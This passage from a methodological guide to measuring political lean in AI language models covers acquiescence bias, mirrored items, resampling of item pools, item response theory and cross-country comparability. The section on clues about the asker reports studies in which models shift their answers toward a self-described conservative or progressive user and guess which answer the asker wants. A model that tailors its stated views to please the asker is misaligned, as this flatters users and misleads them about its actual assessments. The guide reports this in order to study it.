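Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. The position is then 0.3 and the acquiescence is 0.5. The model does favour the statement, but by much less than 0.8. A model with the same position and no acquiescence would have answered 0.3 and -0.3.

Acquiescence creates a false lean when most statements in a list have the same direction. If R of the N statements are right-worded, meaning that agreement counts as right, and L are left-worded, acquiescence of q adds this amount to an equally weighted score:

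q(R - L) / N

With 15 left-worded statements, five right-worded ones and q at 0.5, the score is 0.5 x (5 - 15) / 20 = -0.25, so a model with no political position would appear to lean left. Ten statements in each direction would bring its score to zero, but the answers on individual issues would still be wrong. A tester who wants to report results by issue therefore has to include a reversed version of every item.

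A tendency to agree with statements can't explain the left lean that models show on the Political Compass Test. Törnberg and Schimmel classify agreement as right-leaning on 36 of its propositions and left-leaning on 20, so a model that agreed with everything would land slightly right of centre.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how large acquiescence might be in practice. Their open-weight models gave an average of 4.29 out of 5 to broadly liberal statements and 2.47 to statements from the other side. On a scale from -1 to 1, that is a position of about 0.46 toward the liberal side and acquiescence of 0.19. The true acquiescence may be lower, because the statements weren't exact opposites. A model could believe, without contradiction, both that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and that immigration lowers some wages.

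Braun, by contrast, gave five models, including GPT-4o, thousands of questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they are biased toward answering "no", not toward agreeing. He based this on a comparison with a version that offered two named options. Comparing his "Do you agree" questions with his "Do you disagree" questions instead suggests that four of the models lean toward "yes". A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of the two for each of the 3,394 English items, giving 3,394 yeses in total. GPT-4o gave 3,335, which is close, but the other four gave between 4,076 and 4,414. By the formula above, their acquiescence was between 0.20 and 0.30. Some of this may be confusion about what "yes" means after "Do you disagree", and all five models are now old. Acquiescence clearly varies between models, so it is safest to measure it in each one.

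In MILLSTONE, Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 issues from the debate website ProCon.org and used an AI model to make the questions more neutral. For example, "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between two positions: that a vegetarian diet is beneficial, and that it is not. All five models they ran on the full set favoured the "pro" side on most issues, from 57.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

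This shows that a choice between two positions can still have a positive and a negative side. A preference for "pro" isn't evidence of a left lean, because the pro side is sometimes progressive, as with removing historic statues, and sometimes not political. The pro side may also have the better case on many of these issues. Gemini's figure could easily be due to chance. But if a tester picked mainly issues on which the pro side is left-wing, a preference for "pro" would look like a preference for the left.

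### Clues about who is asking

A question's wording can also contain clues about the person asking it. In the study described earlier, Törnberg and Schimmel found that models gave more Republican answers to a self-described conservative. They collected 30,990 responses from six models on three sets of questions: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz and the Pew poll questions described earlier. They varied only an opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

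With that sentence, five of the six models moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test. GPT-5 went from -1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from -2 to 2, while the sixth model, GPT-4o, stayed left of centre. On the poll questions, the shift for a conservative asker was about eight times the shift for a progressive one. A weaker clue, such as working for a conservative or progressive think tank, had a similar but smaller effect. Presenting the asker as a student, a retiree or "an ordinary American" made little difference.

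The researchers then gave the models 30 especially partisan questions and asked which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the prompt didn't identify the asker, 87% when it said the asker was progressive and 19% when it said the asker was conservative. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and 91% mentioned the multiple-choice format as a clue. If the format alone suggests a political survey, removing loaded words isn't enough to hide the test.

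It is less clear that the models imagine a left-wing researcher. When they described the asker, they placed them at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. A model might also say that the asker wants the Democratic answer because the model itself considers that answer correct. Some models may read the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this reading probably explains part of the shift, but not all of it.

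Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that models adapt to the user's stated ideology, but their results don't show the same imbalance. In six of eight models, answers shifted more for a liberal user than for a conservative one, measured against the answers given to a user who claimed to be ideologically neutral. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the shifts were 0.46 points for the liberal user and 0.16 for the conservative one on the five-point scale. The two studies used different questions, and Törnberg and Schimmel's baseline was a prompt with no stated identity, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the eightfold difference isn't a general property of language models.

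Questions can reveal the asker's politics even when the asker doesn't state them. The phrase "the Kiev regime" does this, so loaded terms may affect a model's answers partly by signaling who is asking. A list made up entirely of one party's complaints could have the same effect, although neither study tested this. Asking each question in a new conversation at least prevents the rest of the list from influencing the answer. The tester can then ask the questions with no stated identity, as a stated liberal and as a stated conservative, and report all three scores.

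### Issues without an exact opposite

Reversed statements are one kind of mirrored pair, a broader technique that also includes Anthropic's paired requests and OpenAI's prompts with opposite slants. The technique works best when there are only two possible answers, as when *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether Russia was "justified" and whether it was "unjustified" in starting the war in Ukraine. The paper also pairs "Should men and women have the same rights?" with "Should men have more rights than women?" Someone who thinks women should have more rights would answer no to both, and the formula would wrongly count this as a tendency to disagree.

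Many policy positions have no single, exact opposite. The opposite of raising immigration could be lowering it or leaving it unchanged. Even "should" and "should not" aren't exact opposites, as Elkins and Chun point out, because someone may think an action is permissible but not required. A tester can instead offer the whole range of options in one question, for example from "increase a lot" to "decrease a lot", and present the range in both orders.

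Mirrored wordings can also differ in strength. "The Ukrainian government" is an ordinary description, while "the Kiev regime" is a hostile label, so the midpoint between them isn't neutral. Across loaded terms and premises, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that wording from the broadly liberal side moved models' answers 0.74 points from those they gave to ordinary election-survey questions. Wording from the other side moved them only 0.23 points in the opposite direction. Averaging the two versions would therefore place a model about a quarter of a point further toward the liberal side than the survey questions did. This figure is approximate because the survey questions covered somewhat different propositions, but the imbalance is a good reason to include a plainly worded version alongside any mirrored pair.

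### Checklist for reviewing an item

- Would supporters of both sides accept the terms as a fair description? If not, replace them or test both sides' terms.
- Does the item assume a disputed fact or include an argument? Take it out, or ask about it separately.
- Could someone disagree for two opposite reasons? If so, offer a range of options.
- Does the item use "not" where a plain verb would do?
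- Which side wants to change current policy, and do the other items balance this?
- Is it about a principle or a measure, and does a measure come with its main cost?
- Is there a true opposite? If there is, ask both versions in separate conversations and report a and b as well as the position.
- What would a stranger guess about the politics of the person who wrote it?

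## Checking how much the result depends on the items

A list of well-worded items is still only one of many that a tester could have chosen. In the 2009 simulation, Walgrave and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for De Stemtest, the Belgian voting guide. They started with 50 statements that political scientists had prepared for the 2007 election. The statements covered a wide range of issues and balanced left-wing and right-wing wording, and the parties had already answered them. A random sample of 1,000 Belgians then agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral on each one.

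The real guide had room for only 36 statements, and there are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 from 50. The researchers drew 500,000 of these sets at random. For each set, they found the party whose answers were closest to each respondent's and counted that party as the guide's advice to that person.

### Half a million versions of one voting guide

The guide would have recommended the Christian Democrats and their allies to 5% of respondents with one set of statements and to 32% with another. The share of respondents it would have matched with the liberals ranged from 0.3% to 23%. The same people answered in every case, and every statement had passed the same checks.

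These are the extremes of half a million draws, and most sets gave results that were closer together:

| Party or alliance | Average share of advice | Standard deviation | Average, weighted | Standard deviation, weighted | 2007 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 3.8% | 2.5 | 3.5% | 2.0 | 6.3% |
| Christian Democrats and N-VA | 16.0% | 4.1 | 12.9% | 5.1 | 29.6% |
| Socialists and Spirit | 39.2% | 7.2 | 35.6% | 8.2 | 16.3% |
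| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 | 11.1% | 3.7 | 19.0% |
| Liberals and Vivant | 6.8% | 3.9 | 7.0% | 8.4 | 18.8% |

The shares were roughly normally distributed for every party except the Greens. The Christian Democrats would therefore have received between 8% and 24% of the advice in about 95% of the sets, which is still a threefold difference.

The weighted columns come from a second version of the simulation, in which a statement counted for more if the party gave its issue more attention in its manifesto. Weighting raised the average standard deviation from 4.3 to 5.5 points, and Walgrave and colleagues conclude that it makes the choice of statements matter more. But most of the increase comes from the liberals, and the Greens' results varied less with weighting. Weighting can make a score unstable when a few statements carry most of the weight, because the result then depends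 on whether those statements are in the set.

The simulation probably understates how much two separately written guides could differ, since any two sets of 36 statements drawn from the same 50 share at least 22. Dutch voters had two such guides in 2006, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison by Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel, which found that only 43% of people who used both received the same advice. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of them, while Kieskompas recommended it to 12%. Some of this difference may come from how the guides calculate a match rather than from their statements.

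StemWijzer's advice also changed sharply between elections. The Christian Democrats received 11% of it in 2002, 3% in 2003 and 15% in 2006. Walgrave and colleagues blame the statements, since Dutch parties and voters are unlikely to have changed that much in four years. But the guide's users may have changed too. In Van Praag's study, the source of these figures, the Socialist Party received 15% of StemWijzer's 2006 advice, not 28%, so the results seem to depend heavily on whose answers a researcher counts. Researchers testing AI models can avoid this problem by giving every list of statements to the same model.

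Some effects of the mix of statements are predictable. *A perfect match?* (Lefevere and Walgrave, 2014), which also used De Stemtest, found that including more statements about the left-right divide matched more left-wing voters with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing ones. It also favoured parties with more extreme positions on that divide. Including more statements about salient issues put parties at a disadvantage. Similarly, when a tester looks for the party closest to an AI model, extra left-right items make it easier to see which side the model is on, but they may also match it with a more radical party.

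Naming only the closest party makes a result fragile, because a tiny change can alter which party comes first. Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026), in *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, examined a Danish guide that compares users with candidates on 20 questions. The guide gives each candidate between 0 and 36 penalty points per question, depending on how far apart the two answers are and how important the user considers the question. When the researchers added one point to the penalty for identical answers, the candidate in first place changed for 23% to 27% of simulated users, depending on which importance level they adjusted. The party in first place changed for about 8% to 10%. The simulated users answered at random, so they probably had fewer clear matches than real voters do. A lean score changes more gradually because it is an average. A tester who prefers to compare a model with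 parties should report its agreement with all of them.

### Redrawing the items in a model test

A tester can run a similar simulation on an AI model without asking it anything new:

1. Put every item in the pool to the model and store the answers.
2. Draw a set of items at random, calculate S, return the items to the pool and repeat several thousand times.
3. Go back to the full pool, remove one topic at a time and recalculate S.
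4. Publish the full-pool score, the range that contains 95% of the redrawn scores, and the score without each topic.

The spread in step 2 is predictable. If a tester draws n items from a pool of N, the standard error of the score is:

SE = (s / sqrt(n)) x sqrt(1 - n/N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual item scores. If every answer scores either -1 or 1 and the model is near the centre, s is close to 1. Drawing 36 items from 50 then gives a standard error of about 0.09. A model that scores -0.2 on the full pool would score between about -0.37 and -0.03 on 95% of those 36-item sets.

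The second square root makes the error smaller because a set of 36 contains most of the pool. This is appropriate if the tester only wants to know how well the 36 items represent these 50. But readers usually want to know about the model's politics more generally, and the 50 are only some of the possible items. Treating the 36 as a sample from an unlimited pool removes the second square root and raises the standard error to about 0.17. If the model scores -0.2 on the 36 items, the range becomes roughly -0.53 to +0.13, so it is no longer clear that the model leans left.

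Because the two figures differ, a tester can also make a weak test look stable by drawing nearly the whole pool each time. Sets of 49 items from 50 have a standard error of only 0.02, however badly the tester chose the pool. A simple solution is to draw half the pool each time. When n is N/2, the formula reduces to s / sqrt(N), the standard error of the full pool treated as a sample from an unlimited one, which is 0.14 for 50 items.

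Items on the same topic often receive similar answers, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. Suppose the 50 items cover ten topics with five items each, and the answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the score is then 1 + (5 - 1) x 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the standard error of the full pool rises from 0.14 to 0.21. A tester can allow for this by drawing whole topics instead of single items.

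Recalculating the score with one topic removed at a time shows how much each topic contributes to a lean. A model that scores -0.2 on 50 items has given 30 left-wing answers and 20 right-wing ones. If all five of its answers on climate policy were left-wing, its score without that topic is -0.11. If all five of its answers on crime were right-wing, its score without crime is -0.33. When a single topic accounts for nearly half of the lean, as climate does here, the tester should report that instead of simply describing the model as left-leaning.

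To compare two models, the tester should use the same items for both in every draw. Suppose two models give different answers to six of the 50 items, and the first takes the left-wing side on five of those six. Their scores differ by 0.16. The standard error of that difference is about 0.10, compared with about 0.20 if each model had answered a separate list. A difference of 0.16 could still be due to chance, so the tester shouldn't use it to rank the models.

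### Bias in the pool

Neither 0.09 nor 0.17 covers bias in the pool itself, because both measure only chance variation. Every set of 36 comes from the same pool, with the same gaps and slanted wording, so if the pool has no items on gun ownership, no set will have one either. The larger figure allows for items outside the pool, but only by assuming that the items in it are a random sample of all possible items, when in practice somebody chose them.

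The Belgian simulation has the same limitation. The Socialists received 39% of the advice on average but only 16% of the vote. The pool of statements may have favoured them, but the gap could also exist because people vote for many reasons besides policy. If the pool did favour them, drawing another 500,000 sets from it would not have revealed this. Walgrave and colleagues acknowledge that a different batch of statements might favour different parties.

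Random draws also can't show how far a tester could shift the score on purpose. A tester who already knows that a model gives 30 left-wing and 20 right-wing answers can pick 36 items that produce any score from -0.67 to +0.11. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), a study of how people could manipulate voting guides, estimates that the choice of questions could increase a party's visibility by as much as 261%. Fixing the list before seeing any model's answers protects well against this, especially if the tester publishes it in advance.

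The best check on a pool of items is to test the model again with a second pool from a different source. If items from a voting guide, an opinion poll and a collection of user requests all place the model in about the same position, a fault in one source is unlikely to explain the result. If the positions differ, the score depends on the source of the items.

### Smartvote and 48 referendums

Barmettler tested 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and then checked the result with different items. He asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main comparison, each model read the short German summary from the official booklet sent to voters. He then compared the models' votes with the recommendations of the same six parties he had used for Smartvote.

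For each model, he arranged the parties from left to right and calculated Spearman's rho, a rank correlation, between a party's position and the model's agreement with that party. Rho is -1 if agreement falls with every step to the right and +1 if it rises with every step. Across eight models with usable answers, the average was -0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. From Smartvote to the referendums, agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and 33 with the Greens, but by only 6 with the FDP, a centre-right liberal party. Rho was higher on the referendums for all eight models, which gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest his test can produce with eight models.

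An average of +0.34 does not mean that the models became right-wing, because agreement was generally highest in the centre and a rank correlation describes a peak in the middle poorly. With only six parties, the correlation also has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and no model's did on the referendums. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict whether it would side with the left or the right in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

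Two models voted no on most of the 48 proposals, with Grok 4.20 supporting only three and Mistral Large only eight. Barmettler classed 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative, and Grok rejected 21 of the progressive ones and 16 of the conservative ones. On these 40 votes, Grok's S score would be +0.10, a slight right lean, but only because the list contained more progressive proposals. If the two groups counted equally, its score would be -0.03. Grok's tendency to vote no is the caution about change described in the previous section, and on a less balanced list it could easily be mistaken for ideology.

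Barmettler thinks a weaker form of this caution may also explain the other models' results. He says Smartvote's questions are about principles, while a referendum presents a specific bill with its costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals when the trade-offs are stated will agree less with the left, even if its politics are the same. But the contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because Smartvote's minimum wage question names an exact amount and his Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each proposal. The short referendum summaries contained no such arguments, so having both sides in the prompt can't explain why the models moved toward the centre.

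The study also has several limits:

- **Few models.** Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote in 98% of cases, which left eight models, and two of those rejected almost everything.
- **Different answer scales.** On Smartvote, Barmettler used squared distances, so a model that answered "rather yes" still had 75% agreement with a politician who answered "rather no". In a referendum, opposite votes count as no agreement at all. He argues that this can't reverse the direction of the result. Rescoring the Smartvote answers as plain yes or no, then comparing the party rankings, is a direct way to check.
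- **A selected set.** Swiss federal votes usually take place because parliament has changed the constitution, or because enough citizens have signed a petition for an amendment or against a new law. The ballot therefore contains many proposals that parliament's majority has either passed or rejected, and the centre parties are often part of that majority. It is no more a random sample of political questions than Smartvote is.
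- **Memory.** The models may have read about the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98% of the time.

Barmettler replies that remembering the results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. This is not quite right, because the centre parties are usually on the winning side, so a model that repeated the results would agree with them most. His better evidence is that models' votes matched the outcome about as often for referendums held after their release as for earlier ones. But for Llama and Cohere's Command A, this comparison included only eight later referendums each.

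The study is strong evidence that a lean measured with one list of questions may not appear on another, but weaker evidence that models are centrists when they face real decisions. To test the second claim, a researcher would need to put the same policies to the models twice, once as general aims and once as detailed bills, with the same answer options.

### Topics that divide people more and less

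The number of divisive topics in a pool can also affect the score. In *Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) put 32 US survey questions to 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. They classed the presidential race, immigration, abortion and issue ownership (which party would handle an issue better) as highly polarized topics, and foreign policy, discrimination, climate change and misinformation as less polarized. The models leaned clearly left on the highly polarized topics and gave more moderate answers on most of the others.

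The lean was easiest to see when models were asked which candidate they would vote for in the 2024 election. Of the models compared, 26 chose Joe Biden or Kamala Harris more often than Donald Trump, and five chose Trump more often. Twelve chose the Democrat every time, and two chose Trump every time. An average across models can hide this consistency, because firm but opposite views can average out to a moderate one.

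The comparison between the two groups of topics is less convincing, because Yang and colleagues scored them differently. A higher score meant a preference for Democrats on the highly polarized topics, but stronger agreement with a statement or a more accurate answer on the others. A middling score on discrimination therefore shows moderate concern about discrimination, not a position halfway between the parties. The misinformation questions had correct answers, so they measured accuracy rather than political lean. It is also debatable whether climate change belongs outside the highly polarized group, since American parties are deeply divided over it.

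Many models declined to answer, so the researchers tried again with a second prompt designed to overcome refusals. They report that the combined answers from both prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) with those from the first prompt alone. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because the combined answers included every valid answer from the first prompt. The second prompt's answers were less similar to the combined set, at 0.91.

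Törnberg and Schimmel's results, described earlier, are better evidence that divisive items increase the measured lean, because they scored all their poll questions the same way. Their figures imply that the models were closer to Democrats on only about 55% of the less divisive questions, compared with 75–82% of the most divisive ones. Both results are useful, but a tester who publishes only one is in effect choosing how large the lean will look. It is better to report the divisive and less divisive items separately, and to classify them by the gap between parties in a poll.

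### Item response theory

A tester can also estimate from the answers how well each item separates left from right. The simplest way is to correlate respondents' scores on the item with their scores on the whole test. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains that a low correlation suggests the item doesn't measure what the rest of the test measures and may need to be removed.

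Item response theory is a more detailed method from educational testing. It estimates respondents' positions and the properties of the items together. For an item that respondents can accept or reject, a common version is:

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

Here θ is the respondent's position on the scale, with higher values further right. The item's location, b, is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the probability of agreeing changes around that point, and it is negative if agreement is the left-wing answer. Fitting software searches for the values that make the observed answers most likely.

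*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which uses the method for a logic test, gives an example of a sharp item with a discrimination of about 2.45. If a political item had this discrimination and b were 0, a respondent at +0.5 would agree 77% of the time and one at -0.5 only 23% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures would be 56% and 44%, so one answer would be very weak evidence of which respondent gave it. When the model estimates a respondent's position, it gives sharper items more weight, in effect using discrimination as w_i in the formula for S.

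Political scientists have long used similar models to estimate legislators' political positions from their votes. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025), for example, applies such a model to two recent sessions of the US House of Representatives. The method suits legislatures because hundreds of members vote on the same bills.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied item response theory to language models. They prepared 105 statements on economic and social issues, with advice from eight experts and peers. To get respondents with known differences, they trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of a small Llama model, and kept the two originals. Each of the six models responded to every statement 105 times. Another AI model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement, plus a category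 for replies that avoided a position.

Wachter and colleagues analysed avoidance and political position separately, which a forced-choice quiz can't do. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 93% of the time and the original Llama 55% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 13% for their liberal and conservative versions. When the originals did take a position, they fell between those two versions. They conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

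That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements in an average run, so its place on a scale rests on few answers. A model that won't say whether it agrees with a statement may still write one-sided essays. And falling between two partisan versions doesn't make a model centrist, because the midpoint depends on how far the researchers pushed each version.

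The choice of respondents also affects which items look useful. Wachter's team told the partisan versions to reflect liberal or conservative values, so the items with the highest discrimination are those that best separate deliberately partisan models. They may not separate ordinary chatbots as well, because ordinary chatbots differ in subtler ways. Each item had 630 responses, but these came from only six models, and 105 responses from one model are not equivalent to responses from 105 different respondents. The researchers call their work a pilot study and say that results depend strongly on the models used for calibration.

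Their method also assumes that a single scale underlies all the answers, although their statements covered both economic and social issues. A model that leans left on the environment and right on crime doesn't have one position that predicts both. More precisely, the method assumes that two items are related only because both reflect the respondent's position on the scale. Two items about immigration will probably violate this assumption, since they also share a topic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that the assumption isn't about memory of earlier items, so asking each one in a new conversation doesn't help.

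If the items don't all measure a single trait, item response theory with one scale can make a biased pool worse. Suppose 40 of 50 items are about culture and ten are about economics, and respondents' views on the two are only loosely related. The fitted scale will be mostly cultural, and the economic items will have low discrimination on it. A tester who removes them as weak items will end up with a test that looks more consistent but no longer covers economics. Fitting the two groups of items separately avoids this. Some versions of the method use several scales, but they need more data.

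Another weakness of the formula for political items is that it assumes agreement keeps rising or falling from one end of the scale to the other. A far-left respondent may reject a small tax rise because it is too small, and so give the same answer as a conservative. The formula will then place that respondent too far to the right or rate the item as poor.

Because there are few independent AI models, a tester will often do better to estimate a and b from people's answers, such as those of the Swiss parliamentarians or the respondents to a large poll, and then use these values to place the models. This assumes that the items work the same way for AI models as for people, which is a form of measurement invariance.

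Even a tester who prefers a simple average can use the estimates to find mistakes. If an item's discrimination has the opposite sign from the tester's left or right label, either the label is wrong or respondents understood the item differently from its author. The tester should reread the item before deciding whether to relabel, reword or remove it, and then report the score with and without it.

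## Using the same questions in other countries and years

The two main parties in the United States disagree about whether taxes should pay for everyone's healthcare, so a model's answer to that question is some evidence of its politics there. In Britain, the same answer reveals little about which party the model resembles, because Labour and the Conservatives both promise to keep the National Health Service free for patients. The question lacks measurement invariance, the property of measuring the same thing in the same way in different groups, languages or years.

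The item response formula from the previous section shows what can go wrong. An invariant item has the same location b and discrimination a in both countries. Suppose that for the healthcare item a is -2.5 and b is 0 in the United States, while a is -1 and b is 3 in Britain. These invented values give the following chances of agreeing:

| Respondent | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat left of centre (θ = -0.5) | 78% | 97% |
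| Somewhat right of centre (θ = +0.5) | 22% | 92% |

A tester who scored a British conservative with the American values of a and b would probably place that person on the left. If only b differed, the item could still separate left from right within each country, but a is also closer to zero in Britain, so the item is much less useful there.

Researchers check for invariance by fitting a statistical model to several countries at once and testing whether it fits much worse when the questions must have the same properties in every country. Questions often fail this test. *Context Matters*, which used the 2017 European Values Study, found that people in 21 EU countries interpreted questions about concern for Europeans and immigrants differently.

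*Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* uses questions about sexual emancipation to argue that failing the test doesn't always mean people understood the questions differently. One possible reason is that a country's answers can be too similar for the items to correlate. Malka, Lelkes and Soto report an example in the supplement to *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* On a sexual morality scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores appear to be more conservative, the average was 0.94 for Algeria in 2002 and 0.27 for Andorra in 2005. Those averages limit the standard deviation to at most about 0.23 for Algeria and 0.44 for Andorra. Algerians may have understood the questions and simply agreed with each other. Either way, an item that nearly everyone answers alike adds little to a lean score, because it can't show who is on the left.

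### Left and right in different regions

A lean score that averages economic and cultural items assumes that left-wing views on one go with left-wing views on the other. Malka and colleagues tested this with survey data from 99 nations and found that this pattern was uncommon, and that right-wing cultural views more commonly went with left-wing economic ones. In many countries, the main contrast is therefore between people who want to protect both tradition and incomes and people who want more cultural and economic freedom.

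This can completely change a model's apparent position. Let e be its economic score and c its cultural score, each from -1 (left) to 1 (right). An ordinary lean score is (e + c) / 2. Where the main divide is between protection and freedom, a more useful score is (c - e) / 2, which is positive for protection and negative for freedom:

| Model | e | c | Ordinary lean score | Protection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
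| Supports welfare and gay rights | -0.6 | -0.6 | -0.6 | 0 |
| Supports welfare and traditional morality | -0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

The first model looks clearly left-wing in the usual sense but is in the middle of the other divide. The second looks centrist on the ordinary score but is clearly on one side of the other country's main dispute. Reporting e and c separately avoids misreading either model.

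The usual left-right pattern is more common in the West. Enke (2020) found that people's policy views are correlated across domains in a strikingly similar way throughout the Western world. This is compatible with the 99-nation result, since Western countries are a minority of the 99. But Europe has exceptions too. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2026) analysed 1,700 Latvian voters' answers to 27 questions on political issues and found that the voters' attitudes didn't fit neatly into a left-right framework. Pew has also had trouble with the left-right scale in its international surveys, and Clancy and Huang, in *Comparing Left-Right and Progressive-Conservative Ideology Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, explain that the scale doesn't apply in every country and that Pew changed its 2024 survey to try to fill the gap.

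Even where people do use the words "left" and "right", they may use the scale differently. Researchers can check this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary parties or people that every respondent places on the scale. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in placement show how each respondent uses the scale. A common correction assumes that:

y = α + βz

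Here z is a party's true position, y is where the respondent places it, α is how far the respondent shifts every placement to one side, and β is how much the respondent stretches or compresses the scale.

Koedam, Leslie and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions*, used vignettes to compare how experts in Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States place parties on economics. The differences between countries were statistically significant but small, and the corrected positions correlated at 0.992 with the uncorrected ones. Some parties still moved noticeably, and discrepancies were larger between regions than within them.

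Cultural positions are harder to compare. *Who's left, who's right?*, a study of how Europeans use the left-right scale, found that even the order in which people placed the cultural vignettes varied between countries. The formula can't correct this because it only shifts and stretches the scale, which doesn't change the order of the positions. A tester comparing a model's lean across countries can therefore rely more on expert placements of parties on economics than on one left-right scale that also covers culture.

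### GlobalOpinionQA and the American and Chinese press

GlobalOpinionQA, released in 2023 by Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, was the first large attempt to compare a model's opinions with those of people in many countries. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, along with the answers people gave in each country. It compares a model's answers with people's in much the same way as OpinionQA.

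The tested model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some other Western and South American countries. When it was told to answer as someone from China or Russia, its answers moved toward that country's, but sometimes seemed to rely on stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably make its answers resemble those of people who speak the language. The model is now very old. Pew also doesn't ask every question in every country, so two countries' similarity scores can be based on different questions, and using a newer model doesn't fix this.

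Later tests looked at free writing and at where the model comes from. Lim and Röttger wanted to know whether a model's political bias depends more on the language of the prompt or on the country that developed the model. They took their issues from about 13,400 news articles, using American coverage of China and Chinese coverage of the United States. A clustering program grouped the articles, and the researchers chose 30 issues from each side. They then combined the 60 issues with 100 IssueBench writing requests, three framings and two languages:

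60 issues x 100 templates x 3 framings x 2 languages = 36,000 prompts

They gave the prompts to two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the stance of each text. It was about equally accurate in English and Chinese on 500 texts that people had labelled, so a difference in classifier quality probably doesn't explain the language effect. Subtracting the share of texts against an issue from the share in favour gives these results, in percentage points:

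| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +12 | +19 | -22 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3 | +8 | -28 | -11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -6 | -14 | -18 | +23 |
| Qwen-3 | -6 | -16 | -14 | +28 |

In English, all four models wrote more negatively than positively about the China issues, including the two Chinese models. In Chinese, three of the four wrote more positively than negatively, although neutral texts were still the most common for each. On the US issues, switching to Chinese made the Chinese models more negative and the American models more positive. This doesn't fit well with Lim and Röttger's summary that Chinese prompts disfavour the United States, although they find that pattern on specific issues such as Taiwan.

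Lim and Röttger measured the two effects with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same measure of difference as in IssueBench. The average was 0.066 for a change of language and 0.056 for a change of the model's country of origin. The difference is statistically significant but small, and individual issues vary far more:

| Issue | Effect of origin | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs | 0.467 | 0.172 |
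| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |
| China's approach to COVID-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.096 | 0.021 |

The study concludes that language matters most on China-related issues, particularly sovereignty and human rights. But on Tibet and the Uyghurs, two of the clearest examples, the model's origin mattered more than twice as much as language. Testers shouldn't assume that translating the prompts will reveal most of the variation on these subjects. "Origin" covers everything that differs between the American and Chinese models, including their training data, so the study can't show that developers or governments caused the differences deliberately.

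The source of the issues limits what the scores mean. Each half of the list reflects what one country's press writes about the other. American journalists supplied cyber-espionage and fentanyl, and Chinese outlets supplied American gun violence and the plan to annex Greenland. The US half also includes giant panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, so a positive text on a "US issue" isn't always favourable to the United States. The scores also can't be read as left or right, because a text that criticises "the U.S. approach to dealing with gun violence" might call for stricter gun laws or object to the existing ones.

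### Consensus and dispute in each country

A multilingual test also needs a rule for which questions are contested in each country. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, propose one. Their benchmark, X-Value, measures whether models can recognise inappropriate values in an answer, so it doesn't produce a lean score, but its categories are useful for choosing items. The researchers, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Alibaba, sort each issue by scope and by whether a recognised standard exists:

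| | Consensus | Dispute ("pluralism") |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Children's rights, combating crime | Merits of different political systems |
| Regional | Local written laws, locally recognised historical conclusions | Debate over a particular welfare policy |

On a consensus issue, a good answer has to take the accepted side firmly. On a disputed issue, it should include more than one mainstream view without pushing one of them, and respect local "legal red lines". An answer that fails any check fails overall.

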